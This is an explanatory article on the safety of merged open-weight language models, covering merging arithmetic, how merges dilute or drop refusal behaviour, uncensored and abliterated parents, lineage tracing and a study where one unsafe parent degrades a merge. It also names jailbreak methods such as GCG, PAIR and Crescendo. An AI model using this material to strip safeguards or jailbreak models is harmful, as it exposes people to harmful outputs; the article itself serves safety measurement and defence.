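# Safety of Merged Open-Weight Language Models

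## What is a merged model, and how is its safety measured?

A merged model, or merge, is a language model whose weights come from arithmetic on the weights of two or more existing models. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what a model writes. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for download, and anyone with a copy can combine it with other models. People do this to get several skills into one model, such as a maths specialist's and a coding specialist's, often without any training. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of merges on public model hubs in the tens of thousands.

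Most chat assistants are trained to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. This is called safety training. Like its grammar and arithmetic, a model's refusal behavior depends on its weights, so changing the weights can unintentionally weaken it.

### Fine-tuning, base models and task vectors

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text. The resulting raw pretrained model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on chosen data, such as worked maths problems to make a maths specialist, or examples of refusals to teach a model which requests to turn down. The model that fine-tuning starts from is called the base model. It may be a raw pretrained model or a finished assistant that has already had safety training. The models that go into a merge are called its parent models.

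Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave a name to the change that fine-tuning makes: the task vector. To compute it, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, one weight at a time. Adding the whole task vector back to the base gives the fine-tuned model again, and adding half of it gives a model partway there. Task vectors from different fine-tunes of one base can also go into the same sum. In their tests on image classifiers, models built from two added task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. That gives the merging formula:

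> merged weights = base weights + λ₁ × (task vector of parent 1) + λ₂ × (task vector of parent 2) + …

The merge coefficient λ sets how strongly a parent's task vector counts. Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing values on held-out examples of the task. A hobbyist who does the same for a maths merge will find the best λ for maths but won't learn how it affects refusals. Ma and colleagues use a slightly more general formula that applies a function to each task vector before scaling it. Several common merging methods differ mainly in that function.

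The parent models need the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. In practice they also need a common pretrained ancestor, from which they inherit the same order of units within each layer. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that reordering the units in a layer, with matching changes to the layers around it, doesn't change a network's behaviour. Two networks trained separately from scratch can therefore do the same job with their units in different orders, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated units.

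Their survey also gives a bound on the damage from merging. If two parents both sit near a minimum of the same loss, which is the error that training reduces, the loss of their equal average exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most (L/8) × the squared distance between their weights, where L limits how sharply the loss curves. Fine-tunes of one base lie close together, so the bound is small. But it gives little assurance that refusals survive merging. On a harmful prompt, safety training and the removal of refusals push a model towards opposite answers, so a safety-trained parent and an uncensored one don't minimise the same loss.

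### Four merging methods

Linear averaging, the oldest and simplest method, takes the mean or weighted mean of the parents' weights. It is the formula above with coefficients that sum to 1, so the base model's weights cancel out and don't need to be known. With two parents at λ = 0.5, the merged model gets half of each parent's fine-tuning changes.

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, is a variant for two parents. The average of two lists of numbers that point in different directions is shorter than the lists themselves, in the same way that the midpoint of a chord lies inside the circle. Song and Zheng describe this shrinkage as a source of degraded merges. SLERP travels along the arc instead. If Ω is the angle between parents A and B, and α is how far to go from A to B, the result is

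> [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] × A + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] × B

People usually apply SLERP layer by layer. When the parent models' weights are already close together, the angle between them is small and SLERP gives nearly the same weights as the plain average.

TIES combines task vectors in a way meant to stop parents from interfering with each other. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two sources of interference. Small, unimportant changes in one parent can dilute an important change in another, and changes of opposite sign can cancel. The method first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes across parents and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages the nonzero changes that have that sign and adds the result, scaled by λ, to the base. By default, it keeps the largest 20%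 of each parent's changes and uses λ = 1.

In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduce DARE, which sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). A layer's output is mostly a sum of weights times inputs, so dropping changes without rescaling would reduce the fine-tuning's expected contribution to 1 − p of its original size. Rescaling restores it. The researchers could discard 90% of the changes, and in some models 99%, with little loss of skill, while dropping 30% or 40% without rescaling made results noticeably worse. After DARE thins the task vectors, another method, often task arithmetic or TIES, combines them.

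None of these methods takes into account the purpose of a change. TIES selects changes by size and sign, and DARE selects them at random. The same rules therefore apply to a change that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb and to one that improves its algebra.

### Why merging is so cheap

Arcee's open-source tool *mergekit* made model merging accessible to people with no machine-learning budget. The user writes a short configuration file that names the parents, the method, the coefficients and, for methods that need one, the base model. The program then computes and saves the new model and drafts a model card, the description page published with a model. Users can edit the draft, replace it or upload it unchanged. A merged model can also be a parent in another merge.

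Merging takes little computation because it involves no training or training data. Training passes data through a model repeatedly and adjusts the weights each time, which takes expensive graphics processors. Merging reads each weight from disk, does a few multiplications and additions, and writes the result. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, built the program to hold only the block of weights it is working on, so it runs on a laptop with little memory and no graphics processor. A merged model also takes no more computation to run than one of its parents, unless the user has stacked layers from several models into a bigger one, which mergekit also allows and which the formula above does not describe.

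A company normally tests a model for safety after spending a lot of money on training it. Merging has no natural equivalent of this step. A person can make ten merges in an afternoon and upload the one that scores best at maths.

### Uncensored and abliterated models

Some available parent models refuse very few requests. An uncensored model is one whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, by further training or by editing its weights. An abliterated model is an uncensored model made only by editing the weights that produce refusals.

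The labels are a rough guide to behaviour. Ma and colleagues tested two such models related to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a safety-trained assistant from Alibaba that gave harmful answers to 20% of a fixed set of harmful prompts. The model uncensored by further training gave harmful answers to 63%, and the abliterated model to 21%, almost the same as the original. Someone who merges in an "abliterated" parent has to test it to find out whether it adds a lot of compliance with harmful requests or almost none.

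### A worked example

An example with three weights is enough to show how the methods affect refusal. Suppose a raw pretrained base has the weights below. Both parent models are fine-tuned from this base, one with safety training and the other as an uncensored maths model.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Safety-trained parent | 1.4 | 1.9 | −1.0 |
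| Uncensored maths parent | 0.9 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| Task vector of the safety parent | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Task vector of the maths parent | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Merge by averaging, λ = 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Merge by TIES, two largest changes, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | −0.8 |

The numbers are much bigger than life. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually moves a weight by no more than 0.002.

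Averaging dilutes all of the safety parent's changes. The safety parent changed weight 1 by +0.4, which averaging halves to +0.2. The maths parent's change of −0.1 contributes −0.05, so the merged model's change is +0.15, well under half of the safety parent's. On weight 2, the safety parent's small decrease contributes −0.05, but the maths parent's change of +0.3 outweighs it, so the weight increases.

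SLERP dilutes the safety parent's changes here about as much as the plain average does. The angle between the two parents is about 18 degrees, and the halfway point is roughly (1.16, 2.28, −0.91).

TIES keeps one of the safety parent's two changes and discards the other. On weight 1, it trims the maths parent's −0.1, the smallest of that parent's three changes, so the safety parent's +0.4 is kept in full instead of being averaged. On weight 2, the safety parent's −0.1 is not trimmed, but TIES discards it because the sum of −0.1 and +0.6 is positive and the change is negative. The safety parent did not change weight 3, so the maths parent's change there is kept in full.

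Whether the TIES merge still refuses depends on which weights control refusal. If only weight 1 does, the merge refuses as firmly as the safety parent. If refusal also needs weight 2, or if the uncensored parent stopped refusing because of its change to weight 3, the merge may be less safe than the plain average, because it includes the uncensored parent's changes to those two weights at full strength. The arithmetic can't show which case applies, and in a real model nobody can tell by looking at the weights. DARE adds randomness. With p = 0.5, the safety parent's +0.4 change to weight 1 is equally likely to be dropped or doubled to +0.8. Across billions of weights the randomness mostly averages out, at least for abilities that depend on many of them.

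### Where refusal sits: the choice of base

In the worked example, the base was a pretrained model with no safety training, so refusal came only from one parent's task vector. It competed with the other parent's changes, and λ scaled it down.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) provides the cleanest test of that dilution because it merges instruction-tuned models with their own raw bases rather than with a second specialist. This amounts to scaling a single task vector. The paper tested Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B at mixing ratios from 0.1 to 0.9. Scores on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model produces toxic text, fell as the share of the raw base increased, then levelled off near the base's own score, at roughly 43–60%. Scores on WMDP, a quiz on hazardous knowledge, stayed flat, at 60–62% for Qwen. Merging therefore made the models somewhat less likely to avoid toxic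 text but did not add hazardous knowledge.

The paper goes on to call the raw base a "safety floor" and argues that merging it with its instruction-tuned version adds no new risk, because the base is already public and the merge is at least as safe. The argument is reasonable when only those two models are merged, but it doesn't carry over to merges with an uncensored parent, which can be less safe than the base. Even in the two-model case, it doesn't account for usefulness. A raw base is hard to use because it follows instructions badly, so a merge that refuses about as little as the base but follows instructions much better could be more useful to someone with bad intentions than either starting point.

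If the base is instead a safety-trained assistant, refusal is already in the base weights, which enter the formula at full strength whatever λ is. Suppose the safety-trained model (1.4, 1.9, −1.0) is the base, and someone fine-tunes it on maths into (1.4, 2.5, −0.8). The maths task vector is (0, +0.6, +0.2), so weight 1 stays at 1.4 for every λ. Refusal can still suffer, but only if the fine-tuning damaged it by changing the weights it depends on. Ma and colleagues study this arrangement, with assistants such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base and maths or uncensored models as the parents.

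It matters whether a parent descends from the safety-trained base, because mergekit uses whatever model the user names in the configuration file as the base. If a user names the safety-trained model as the base for the uncensored maths parent from the worked example, which came from the raw model, the subtraction gives a task vector of (−0.5, +0.7, +0.2). Most of the −0.5 on weight 1 is the safety training in reverse, since the maths parent never had it. TIES with the two largest changes and λ = 1 keeps that −0.5 and produces (0.9, 2.6, −1.0), which loses the safety parent's main change. With the raw model as the base, the same two parents kept that change in full. Averaging gives 1.15 on weight 1 either way, because the base cancels. A user who names the safe model as the base as a precaution can therefore end up with a less safe merge.

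Research showed from the start that task vectors transfer behavior as readily as skills. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic online comments, which raised the share of its outputs that a classifier labeled toxic from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%, with little effect on fluency. Merging can therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on which task vectors are used and whether they are added or subtracted.

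People building merges have mostly measured things other than safety. Goddard and colleagues demonstrated mergekit by merging Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Both descend from the raw Llama 2 7B. In this raw-base case, the chat model's safety training reaches the merge only as part of a diluted vector. The linear merge scored 39.1% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 38.4% for Meditron and 35.9% for the chat model. The comparison used three medical and three general benchmarks, none of which contained a harmful request.

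### How safety is scored

Researchers usually measure refusal by sending a model harmful requests and counting how often it complies. Ma and colleagues send 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection built for this purpose, to each of 120 merged models. This produces 48,000 answers, too many for people to read, so they use a judge model, a language model trained to classify text, to label each answer as harmful or not.

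The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. If 80 out of 400 answers are harmful, the rate is 20%, and a lower rate is safer. Other researchers report an alignment score, the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier rates safe, so a higher score is safer. With the same prompts and the same judge, an attack success rate of 20% is an alignment score of 80%. The conversion is unreliable across studies because different prompts or a different judge can change the result a lot.

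Ma and colleagues' audit of their own scoring shows how much the choice of judge can change the attack success rate. They used two judges, HarmBench's classifier and Meta's Llama Guard 3, and counted an attack as successful only if both called the answer unsafe. Llama Guard alone gave attack success rates 10 to 40 points higher than this joint rule. The researchers then labelled 100 answers by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. HarmBench's classifier scored 0.78, Llama Guard 0.42 and the joint rule 0.66, so the joint rule agreed with the human labels less well than HarmBench's classifier alone. The sample is small, but the judges differ enough that a five-point gap between two merges in different papers means very little.

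A merge can also look safe because it is broken. If merging damages a model so badly that it refuses everything or can't give a useful answer, its attack success rate will be low. Ma and colleagues therefore report scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, alongside the safety results. They also keep the system prompt and chat formatting the same across all merges, so that differences in setup aren't mistaken for differences in safety.

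A static test sends each harmful prompt once, exactly as written. It takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and resembles what a careless or curious user might type. An adaptive attack is closer to what a determined attacker does, which is to try again after a refusal. GCG uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and Crescendo works up to the request over several turns of conversation. A merge that does well on a static test can still do badly under an adaptive attack.

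Adaptive attacks take much more computing time, so researchers test them on fewer requests. Ma and colleagues ran GCG on 50 randomly chosen requests per merge, with 100 search steps each. An attack success rate of 28% on 50 requests has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 42%, so only large differences between merges are credible. The success rate also depends on how long the search runs. When Ma and colleagues extended it to 500 steps on maths merges built on Qwen2.5-7B, the rate reached 40%, higher than any of those merges had shown at 100 steps. An adaptive score is therefore best read as a lower limit on the success rate a more persistent attacker could achieve.

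## How many merges are in circulation, and can their parents be traced?

Nobody has published an exact count of merged models. The best current figure is still Ma and colleagues' rough estimate of tens of thousands across public hubs, the websites where people publish and download models. Hugging Face (2026), the largest hub, reported more than 2 million public models, including image, speech and other non-language models. If nearly all merges are on that site, they would make up roughly 1% to 5% of its models.

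### What the counts leave out

A low share is consistent with the largest survey of Hugging Face, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which covers 1.86 million models and links each one to the parents its publisher declared. The survey found merges "considerably more rare" than other types of derivative, which include fine-tunes, adapters (small files of weight changes loaded on top of a model) and quantized copies (with weights rounded to save memory).

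That remark is in a footnote and includes no number, because the researchers left merges out of their main analysis. They wanted family trees in which each model has one parent. When they measured the depth of the trees, they kept only the first parent listed for each merge.

*hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table hosted on Hugging Face, has a similar gap. It sorts about 424,000 derivatives of models from 20 organisations by type, and its "Merged" column is 0 in every row. The zeros must come from how the table was compiled, since it includes Meta, whose Llama models people have been merging for years. The other columns add up exactly to the total in every row, so the compiler either left merges out or filed them under another type. They may be in the "Other" column, which has about 6,000 models. If all of those were merges, they would make up 1.4% of the derivatives, but that is a guess.

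Any count also goes out of date quickly. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with 180 to 210 new ones a day.

Merges matter more among language models than their share of the whole site suggests. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) mapped about 63,000 of the better-documented models and found that merging was about 35 times more common in language than in computer vision. Merged language models were often more popular than their parents. Their descendants had 30% more downloads, on average, than the descendants of comparable models that weren't merges.

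Merges make up only a small share of downloads of popular models. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) hired annotators to label 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads. Merges made up 3.8% of the sample's downloads in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. Only about 20% of the 2025 downloads were of text generators, so even if every merge in the sample was a text generator, merges were at most about 6% of text-generation downloads. The sample leaves out rarely downloaded models, such as a hobbyist's merge with 50 downloads.

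### What model cards record

Most of these counts depend on what publishers declare. If someone uploads a merge without naming its parents, it looks like any other model in the site's records. So missing documentation makes merges hard to both count and trace.

Laufer and colleagues could retrieve a model card for 67% of the models in their survey. The median card was 238 words long, and a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives have a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". That wording comes from fine-tuning and adapter software and does not appear in the cards of merges.

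Horwitz and colleagues say in one passage that over 50% of models lack cards, and in another that over 60% do. Laufer and colleagues' figure implies 33%, which is probably more accurate because they fetched the cards model by model and report the exact number they got, 1,247,149. The estimates may differ partly because the two groups disagree over what counts as a card, since the shortest in Laufer and colleagues' collection is 11 characters long.

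Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models specify a parent. Some of the rest have no parent to specify because they were trained from scratch. The figure covers models of every type, so the share for merges alone could be higher or lower.

Merges need more documentation than other derivatives. A fine-tune can be traced to its parent with one declaration, but a merge requires a complete list of parents, any of which may also be a merge. With two parents at each step, a model can have sixteen ancestors four generations back, and a single undeclared parent can conceal that one of them was uncensored. Laufer and colleagues found some lineages nearly 40 generations deep. Hugging Face staff have described the lineage of merges as unclear.

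A merge's name seldom helps much in tracing its parents. For example, mergekit-community is a shared Hugging Face account for models that the public makes with mergekit's web tool. The name of one of these models, Qwen2.5-14B-ties-1M, gives the model family and apparently the merging method, but not which fine-tunes were merged.

### Merges known to be uncensored

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most direct count of uncensored merges. It surveys Hugging Face repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repository is the page and files for one upload.

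The researchers searched for 43 terms strongly associated with uncensored models and 12 others whose meaning depends on context, including Chinese and Japanese terms. They also collected everything published by 15 prolific producers. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify the resulting 17,727 candidates, and it rejected 30% as false positives. The remaining 12,360 repositories were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 178 malicious datasets and 547 merges (4.4%). The merges most often involved Llama and Mistral models.

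GPT-5 labelled the 547 merges as uncensored, but nobody established how they behave. 10a Labs did not compare the labels with human judgements or measure how often they were wrong. Some of the 547 may refuse about as often as an ordinary assistant, as the abliterated model tested by Ma and colleagues did. 10a Labs cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so the label is informative but far from exact.

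The search probably missed more merges than it wrongly included. A merge became a candidate only if it matched the search terms or its publisher was one of the 15 producers. People who want an uncensored model tend to advertise it as uncensored, but someone who wants a better coding model and happens to include an uncensored parent has no reason to mention it.

People can easily include an abliterated model in a merge by accident. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) drew on 12 public fine-tunes for each base model. The list for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct includes specialists in maths, coding and safety as well as one abliterated model, and the list for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct includes one labelled as abliterated. Someone who picked three models at random from either list would get the abliterated one a quarter of the time. If they called the result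 a maths and coding merge, a keyword search for uncensored models would probably miss it.

The categories also leave some merges uncounted because GPT-5 gave each repository a single label. A compressed copy of an uncensored merge would normally count as a copy, and there are on average 2.4 copies for each original uncensored model. The survey also excludes private repositories and other hosting sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

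The supply of possible uncensored parents has also grown. In November 2025 people began using Heretic, a tool that abliterates a model with a single command. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before that and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

Some of these uploads later disappear, which makes lineage harder to trace. The account Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies when 10a Labs collected their data, but its profile and models are no longer on Hugging Face. Other people's copies of a deleted model remain in circulation, as do merges that include it, but their model cards may name a parent whose repository no longer exists.

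### Inferring uncensored models from lineage

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models that aren't labeled as such. They reasoned that these models can be identified through their relatives. For example, the model card of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't say that the model is uncensored, but its metadata lists a training dataset with known harmful content. In the researchers' tests, the model answered 93% of their prompts.

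The researchers built a graph of 17,104 language models and their associated datasets. Each link records how one item was made from another, for instance by fine-tuning, merging, compression or abliteration. Starting with labels for 1,218 uncensored models, 89 uncensored datasets and 82 censored ones, they trained a neural network to predict the remaining labels from each item's description and links. It labelled 11,598 models as uncensored, about two thirds of the graph.

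To check the result, the researchers drew 84 of these models at random and confirmed that all were uncensored, so the share of wrong labels is probably below 4%. This check can't measure how many uncensored models the method missed.

The definition of "uncensored" explains much of the total. 10a Labs count an original model as uncensored only if someone intentionally changed its safety behaviour. Lin and colleagues count any model that can produce harmful content because it lacks proper safeguards. That includes pretrained models that never had safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million downloads. By their definition, a merge of two ordinary fine-tunes of Mistral-7B-v0.1 can be uncensored even if nobody removed any safeguards.

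The broad definition is useful for estimating how many available models will answer harmful requests, but it is misleading as a count of models whose refusals someone removed. The two totals, 11,598 and 12,360, are close by coincidence, because 10a Labs' figure is mostly compressed copies and Lin and colleagues' figure includes base models that 10a Labs would not count. The 11,598 total also combines merges with fine-tunes and copies, so it can't replace 547 as the count of uncensored merges.

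Lineage is also a weaker guide to the behaviour of merges than to that of most other derivatives. A compressed copy usually behaves much like the original, but a merge's behaviour also depends on how its parents were combined, so it would remain uncertain even if its lineage were completely and accurately recorded.

### Tracing parents from the weights

When a model's documentation is missing or wrong, its weights still hold some evidence of its parentage. Identifying its broad family is the easier part. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran an existing test that compares models' outputs. It recognised 146 of 160 fine-tunes as descendants of their base model, with one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. Their own method then determines which of two related models came first.

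Suppose an auditor knows that one of two models, A and B, is the other's parent, but not which. The auditor adds a witness W, another model from the same family, and computes the cosine between two changes in weights, from A to B and from A to W. The cosine is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The auditor then repeats the calculation from B, using the changes from B to A and from B to W.

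If A is the parent, the changes from A to B and from A to W come from separate fine-tuning runs and are usually almost unrelated, so their cosine is near 0. The changes from the child B to A and from B to W both undo B's own fine-tuning, so they point partly in the same direction and their cosine is higher. The model with the lower cosine is therefore the likely parent.

In symbols, let c be the cosine between the task vectors of the child and the witness, and let r be the length of the child's task vector divided by the length of the witness's. The score starting from the parent is simply c. The score starting from the child is

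> (r − c) / √(r² + 1 − 2rc)

The child scores higher than the parent whenever c is less than r/2. For two unrelated task vectors of equal length (c = 0, r = 1), the parent scores 0 and the child scores 0.71. Across 16 families of language models, Li and colleagues measured averages of 0.02 for parents and 0.55 for children.

With one witness, the method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions. It tends to fail when the child's changes are much smaller than the witness's, or when the two are near-duplicates. For example, three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B from different accounts had task vectors with a cosine of at least 0.9999. The correct answers came from the lineage that publishers declared on Hugging Face, so wrong declarations would affect the score.

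Li and colleagues also merged pairs of fine-tunes from the same base, using TIES or SLERP in equal or 25/75 proportions, and tested whether their method could detect that the merge descended from the base. With one witness, it was correct about 96% to 97% of the time. Averaging over all the available witnesses raised this to between 97.5% and 100%. They did not try to identify the parents of a merge, and they make no claim about merges that combine different families.

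This is little help to someone worried about an uncensored parent. The method might correctly place an undocumented merge under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but all 12 fine-tunes on the earlier list, including the abliterated one, come from that model. The method would give the same answer for all 4,083 possible combinations of two or more parents from those 12.

A user who suspects a particular parent could in principle do better by comparing task vectors directly. If someone averages two fine-tunes whose task vectors are equally long and at right angles, the merge's task vector has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Its cosine with an uninvolved fine-tune of the same base would usually be close to 0, because the median between separate fine-tunes in Li and colleagues' data was 0.0006. They did not test this use, though, and it would be least reliable for a parent whose uncensoring changed the weights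 only slightly. If that parent's task vector is a tenth as long as the other's, its cosine with the merge falls to about 0.1. Two fine-tunes can have a higher cosine than that even when neither is a parent of the other. For example, a Bulgarian and a Ukrainian fine-tune from the same institute had a cosine of 0.58.

The comparison also requires the suspected parent's weights, so it can't detect an uncensored parent that its publisher has deleted, or one that was never public, unless the user has a copy of it or a closely related model.

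## What happens when one parent is unsafe?

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli et al., 2024) was the first study to measure how merging affects a model's refusals. Hammoud and colleagues found that an unsafe parent can make a merged model much less safe than its safe parent, and sometimes less safe than every parent. The size of the drop depended heavily on how they chose the merge coefficients, and in one pair the unsafe parent did little damage, so the results support a narrower claim than the subtitle.

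### The 2024 experiment

The researchers used five models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct are general assistants with safety training. The other three are specialists: MAmmoTH-2 in science and maths, WizardMath in maths, and OpenBioLLM in biology and medicine. Their makers fine-tuned them for these subjects, not to remove refusals, but the specialists refused harmful requests less often than the assistants did.

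To score a model, the researchers sent it once each of 1,733 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, then labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Mistral's alignment score was 91.5 and MAmmoTH's was 64.8. With this many prompts, the sampling error is about two points either way.

They merged the models with TIES, SLERP and DARE-TIES (DARE followed by TIES). The assistant always served as the base model.

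The researchers first chose the coefficients in two ways that ignored safety. One was grid search, which tries a fixed set of settings and keeps the best. For two parents merged by TIES, they tried nine combinations of coefficient and trimming level and kept the merge with the highest accuracy on subject exams. The other was EvoMM, an evolutionary search that builds a small batch of merges with random coefficients, scores each one, draws new coefficients close to the best and repeats. A merge scored well if it closely reproduced the specialists' answers to a set of subject questions.

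The table gives alignment scores for the TIES merges. The last column is for the researchers' remedy, which adds safety data to the evolutionary search.

| Parents and their scores | Mean of parents | Grid search | Tuned for subject accuracy only | Tuned with safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 91.5, MAmmoTH 64.8 | 78.2 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 97.9, OpenBioLLM 48.3 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
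| Mistral 91.6, WizardMath 80.0, MAmmoTH 65.0 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

The results for Mistral and MAmmoTH fit the subtitle. Grid search produced a merge with a safety score about 5 points below the parents' average, and tuning for accuracy alone produced one about 17 points below it. The second merge also scored 3 points lower than MAmmoTH, though that gap is barely larger than sampling error.

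The Llama pair showed the opposite pattern. OpenBioLLM was the least safe parent in the experiment and gave harmful answers to more than half of the prompts. Yet the grid-search merge scored 16 points above the midpoint, and even the accuracy-tuned merge scored 7 points above it.

The worst result came from merging three parents with accuracy-only tuning. That merge scored 49.1, about 30 points below the parents' average and 16 below MAmmoTH. The gap is much too large to be sampling error. The three accuracy-tuned merges scored 60.6, 80.1 and 48.3 with DARE-TIES, almost the same as with TIES.

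Hammoud and colleagues also tested a merge someone else had published. The model, mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, combines seven public models using DARE and had more than 3,000 downloads by June 2024. Three of its parents scored between 91.9 and 93.0 for safety, one scored 79.2, and three scored about 62. The parents averaged 77.5, but the merge scored 53.0, almost 9 points below its least safe parents. The researchers added that it wasn't consistently better than its parents at other tasks either, so its users gained little from a model that refused less often.

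### How a merge can be less safe than every parent

A merged model's alignment score can fall outside the range of its parents' scores. Hammoud and colleagues don't explain why, but the arithmetic of task vectors may be one reason when the merge includes several specialists.

Suppose refusal had a single strength, equal to 1 in the assistant and 1 − d in a specialist, where d is the amount of refusal the specialist lacks. If this strength changed in proportion to the weights, merging the assistant with two specialists would give a strength of

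> 1 − λ₁d₁ − λ₂d₂

The two losses add up. Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.3 for one specialist and 0.6 for the other. With both coefficients at 0.5, the merge has a strength of 0.55, which is between the parents. With both at 1, its strength is 0.1, far below the weaker specialist's 0.4. TIES softens this effect by averaging changes to the same weight. But where only one specialist's change survives trimming, TIES applies it without averaging, so losses in different weights can still add up.

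With a single specialist, the strength is 1 − λd, which is lower than the specialist's only if λ is above 1. Something else may therefore explain why accuracy tuning left the Mistral and MAmmoTH merge below MAmmoTH. Some of MAmmoTH's safe answers may have been just muddled or irrelevant, and merging in an assistant that follows instructions well could turn some of them into clear, harmful ones. The experiment didn't check for this.

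The tuning method probably contributed as well. EvoMM used the probability that the merged model assigned to answers written by the specialists as a proxy for accuracy. A specialist assigns high probability to its own answers, so this score pulls the search towards the specialist's weights. The accuracy-tuned merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH does look more like MAmmoTH than Mistral, scoring 52.0% on science and maths exams, compared with 53.1% for MAmmoTH and 49.6% for Mistral. Grid search found a merge that was both safer and more accurate, at 53.7%.

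The very low scores in the table partly reflect poor tuning data, because the specialists had also written the questions used in the search. For the Llama pair, Hammoud and colleagues repeated the accuracy-only search with 1,000 real exam questions, which the models still answered themselves. The alignment score rose from 79.8 to 89.7, about level with grid search, and accuracy rose from 73.2% to 73.8%. This closed more than half of the gap between accuracy-only tuning and the remedy. A hobbyist who tunes on real exam questions may therefore do less damage.

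### Tuning the coefficients on refusals

The remedy treats refusal as one more skill for the merge to keep. Hammoud and colleagues build two sets of 1,000 questions and answers and then tune on both:

1. An uncensored model, Dolphin 2.9, writes harmful questions on 14 topics, from animal abuse to terrorism.
2. Every parent answers every question. Llama Guard 2 identifies the refusals, and the program keeps one of them at random. If no parent refuses, it discards the question. The safest parent refuses most often, so it supplies the largest share.
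3. Each specialist writes questions in its own field, following three examples, and answers them.
4. EvoMM searches for coefficients as before, but now scores each candidate merge on both sets.

The score for a candidate merge is

> total score = safety score + α × subject score

Each part is the negative cross-entropy between the merge's output and the collected answers, so it is higher when the merge assigns those answers higher probability. The search looks for the coefficients with the highest total. A larger α gives the subject more weight.

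The remedy raised alignment scores in the TIES merges by 16 to 28 points over accuracy-only tuning, which was a weak baseline. The gains over grid search were 5.4 points for the Mistral pair, 6.7 for the Llama pair and 0.1 for the three-parent merge. With DARE-TIES, the three-parent merge improved from 72.8 under grid search to 81.1.

The remedy also brings some merges closer to the safe parent than others. The Llama merge scored 96.0 on safety, less than 2 points below Llama 3, and it beat both parents on biology exams, with 73.6% against 71.8% for OpenBioLLM and 68.9% for Llama 3. The Mistral merge scored 78.1, no better than the midpoint of its parents, and gave harmful answers to 22% of the prompts, compared with 8.5% for Mistral. The search can change how much of a specialist goes into the merge and how heavily to trim it, but it can't separate the specialist's knowledge from its failure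 to refuse harmful requests.

The merges lost little or no accuracy. Compared with grid search, the TIES merges lost 0.5 points in biology and gained 0.5 in science and maths. The three-parent merge gained 0.4 points on each of its two reasoning tests. The largest loss was 0.9 points, by a DARE-TIES merge on a common-sense reasoning test.

Hammoud and colleagues set α to 0.3 because it gave the best accuracy in the Llama pair. Values up to 0.5 made little difference. At α = 1, the alignment score fell to 88.9 and accuracy fell slightly to 73.4%, so putting more weight on the subject reduced safety without improving accuracy. Even α = 0, which drops the subject questions, gave competitive accuracy. This is probably because the search adjusts only a few numbers, so it can do little damage to a skill already in the specialist's weights.

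Some of the smaller gains may be noise. When the researchers raised the number of questions in each set from 200 to 500, the alignment score fell from 95.6 to 93.0, then rose to 96.0 with 1,000. More data shouldn't make refusals worse, so repeated searches could easily differ by 2 or 3 points. Adding safety data to LM-Cocktail, a quicker method that weights each model by how well it predicts the collected answers, produced gains of about that size, with 1.9 points for the Mistral pair, 1.5 for the Llama pair and 3.0 for the three parents.

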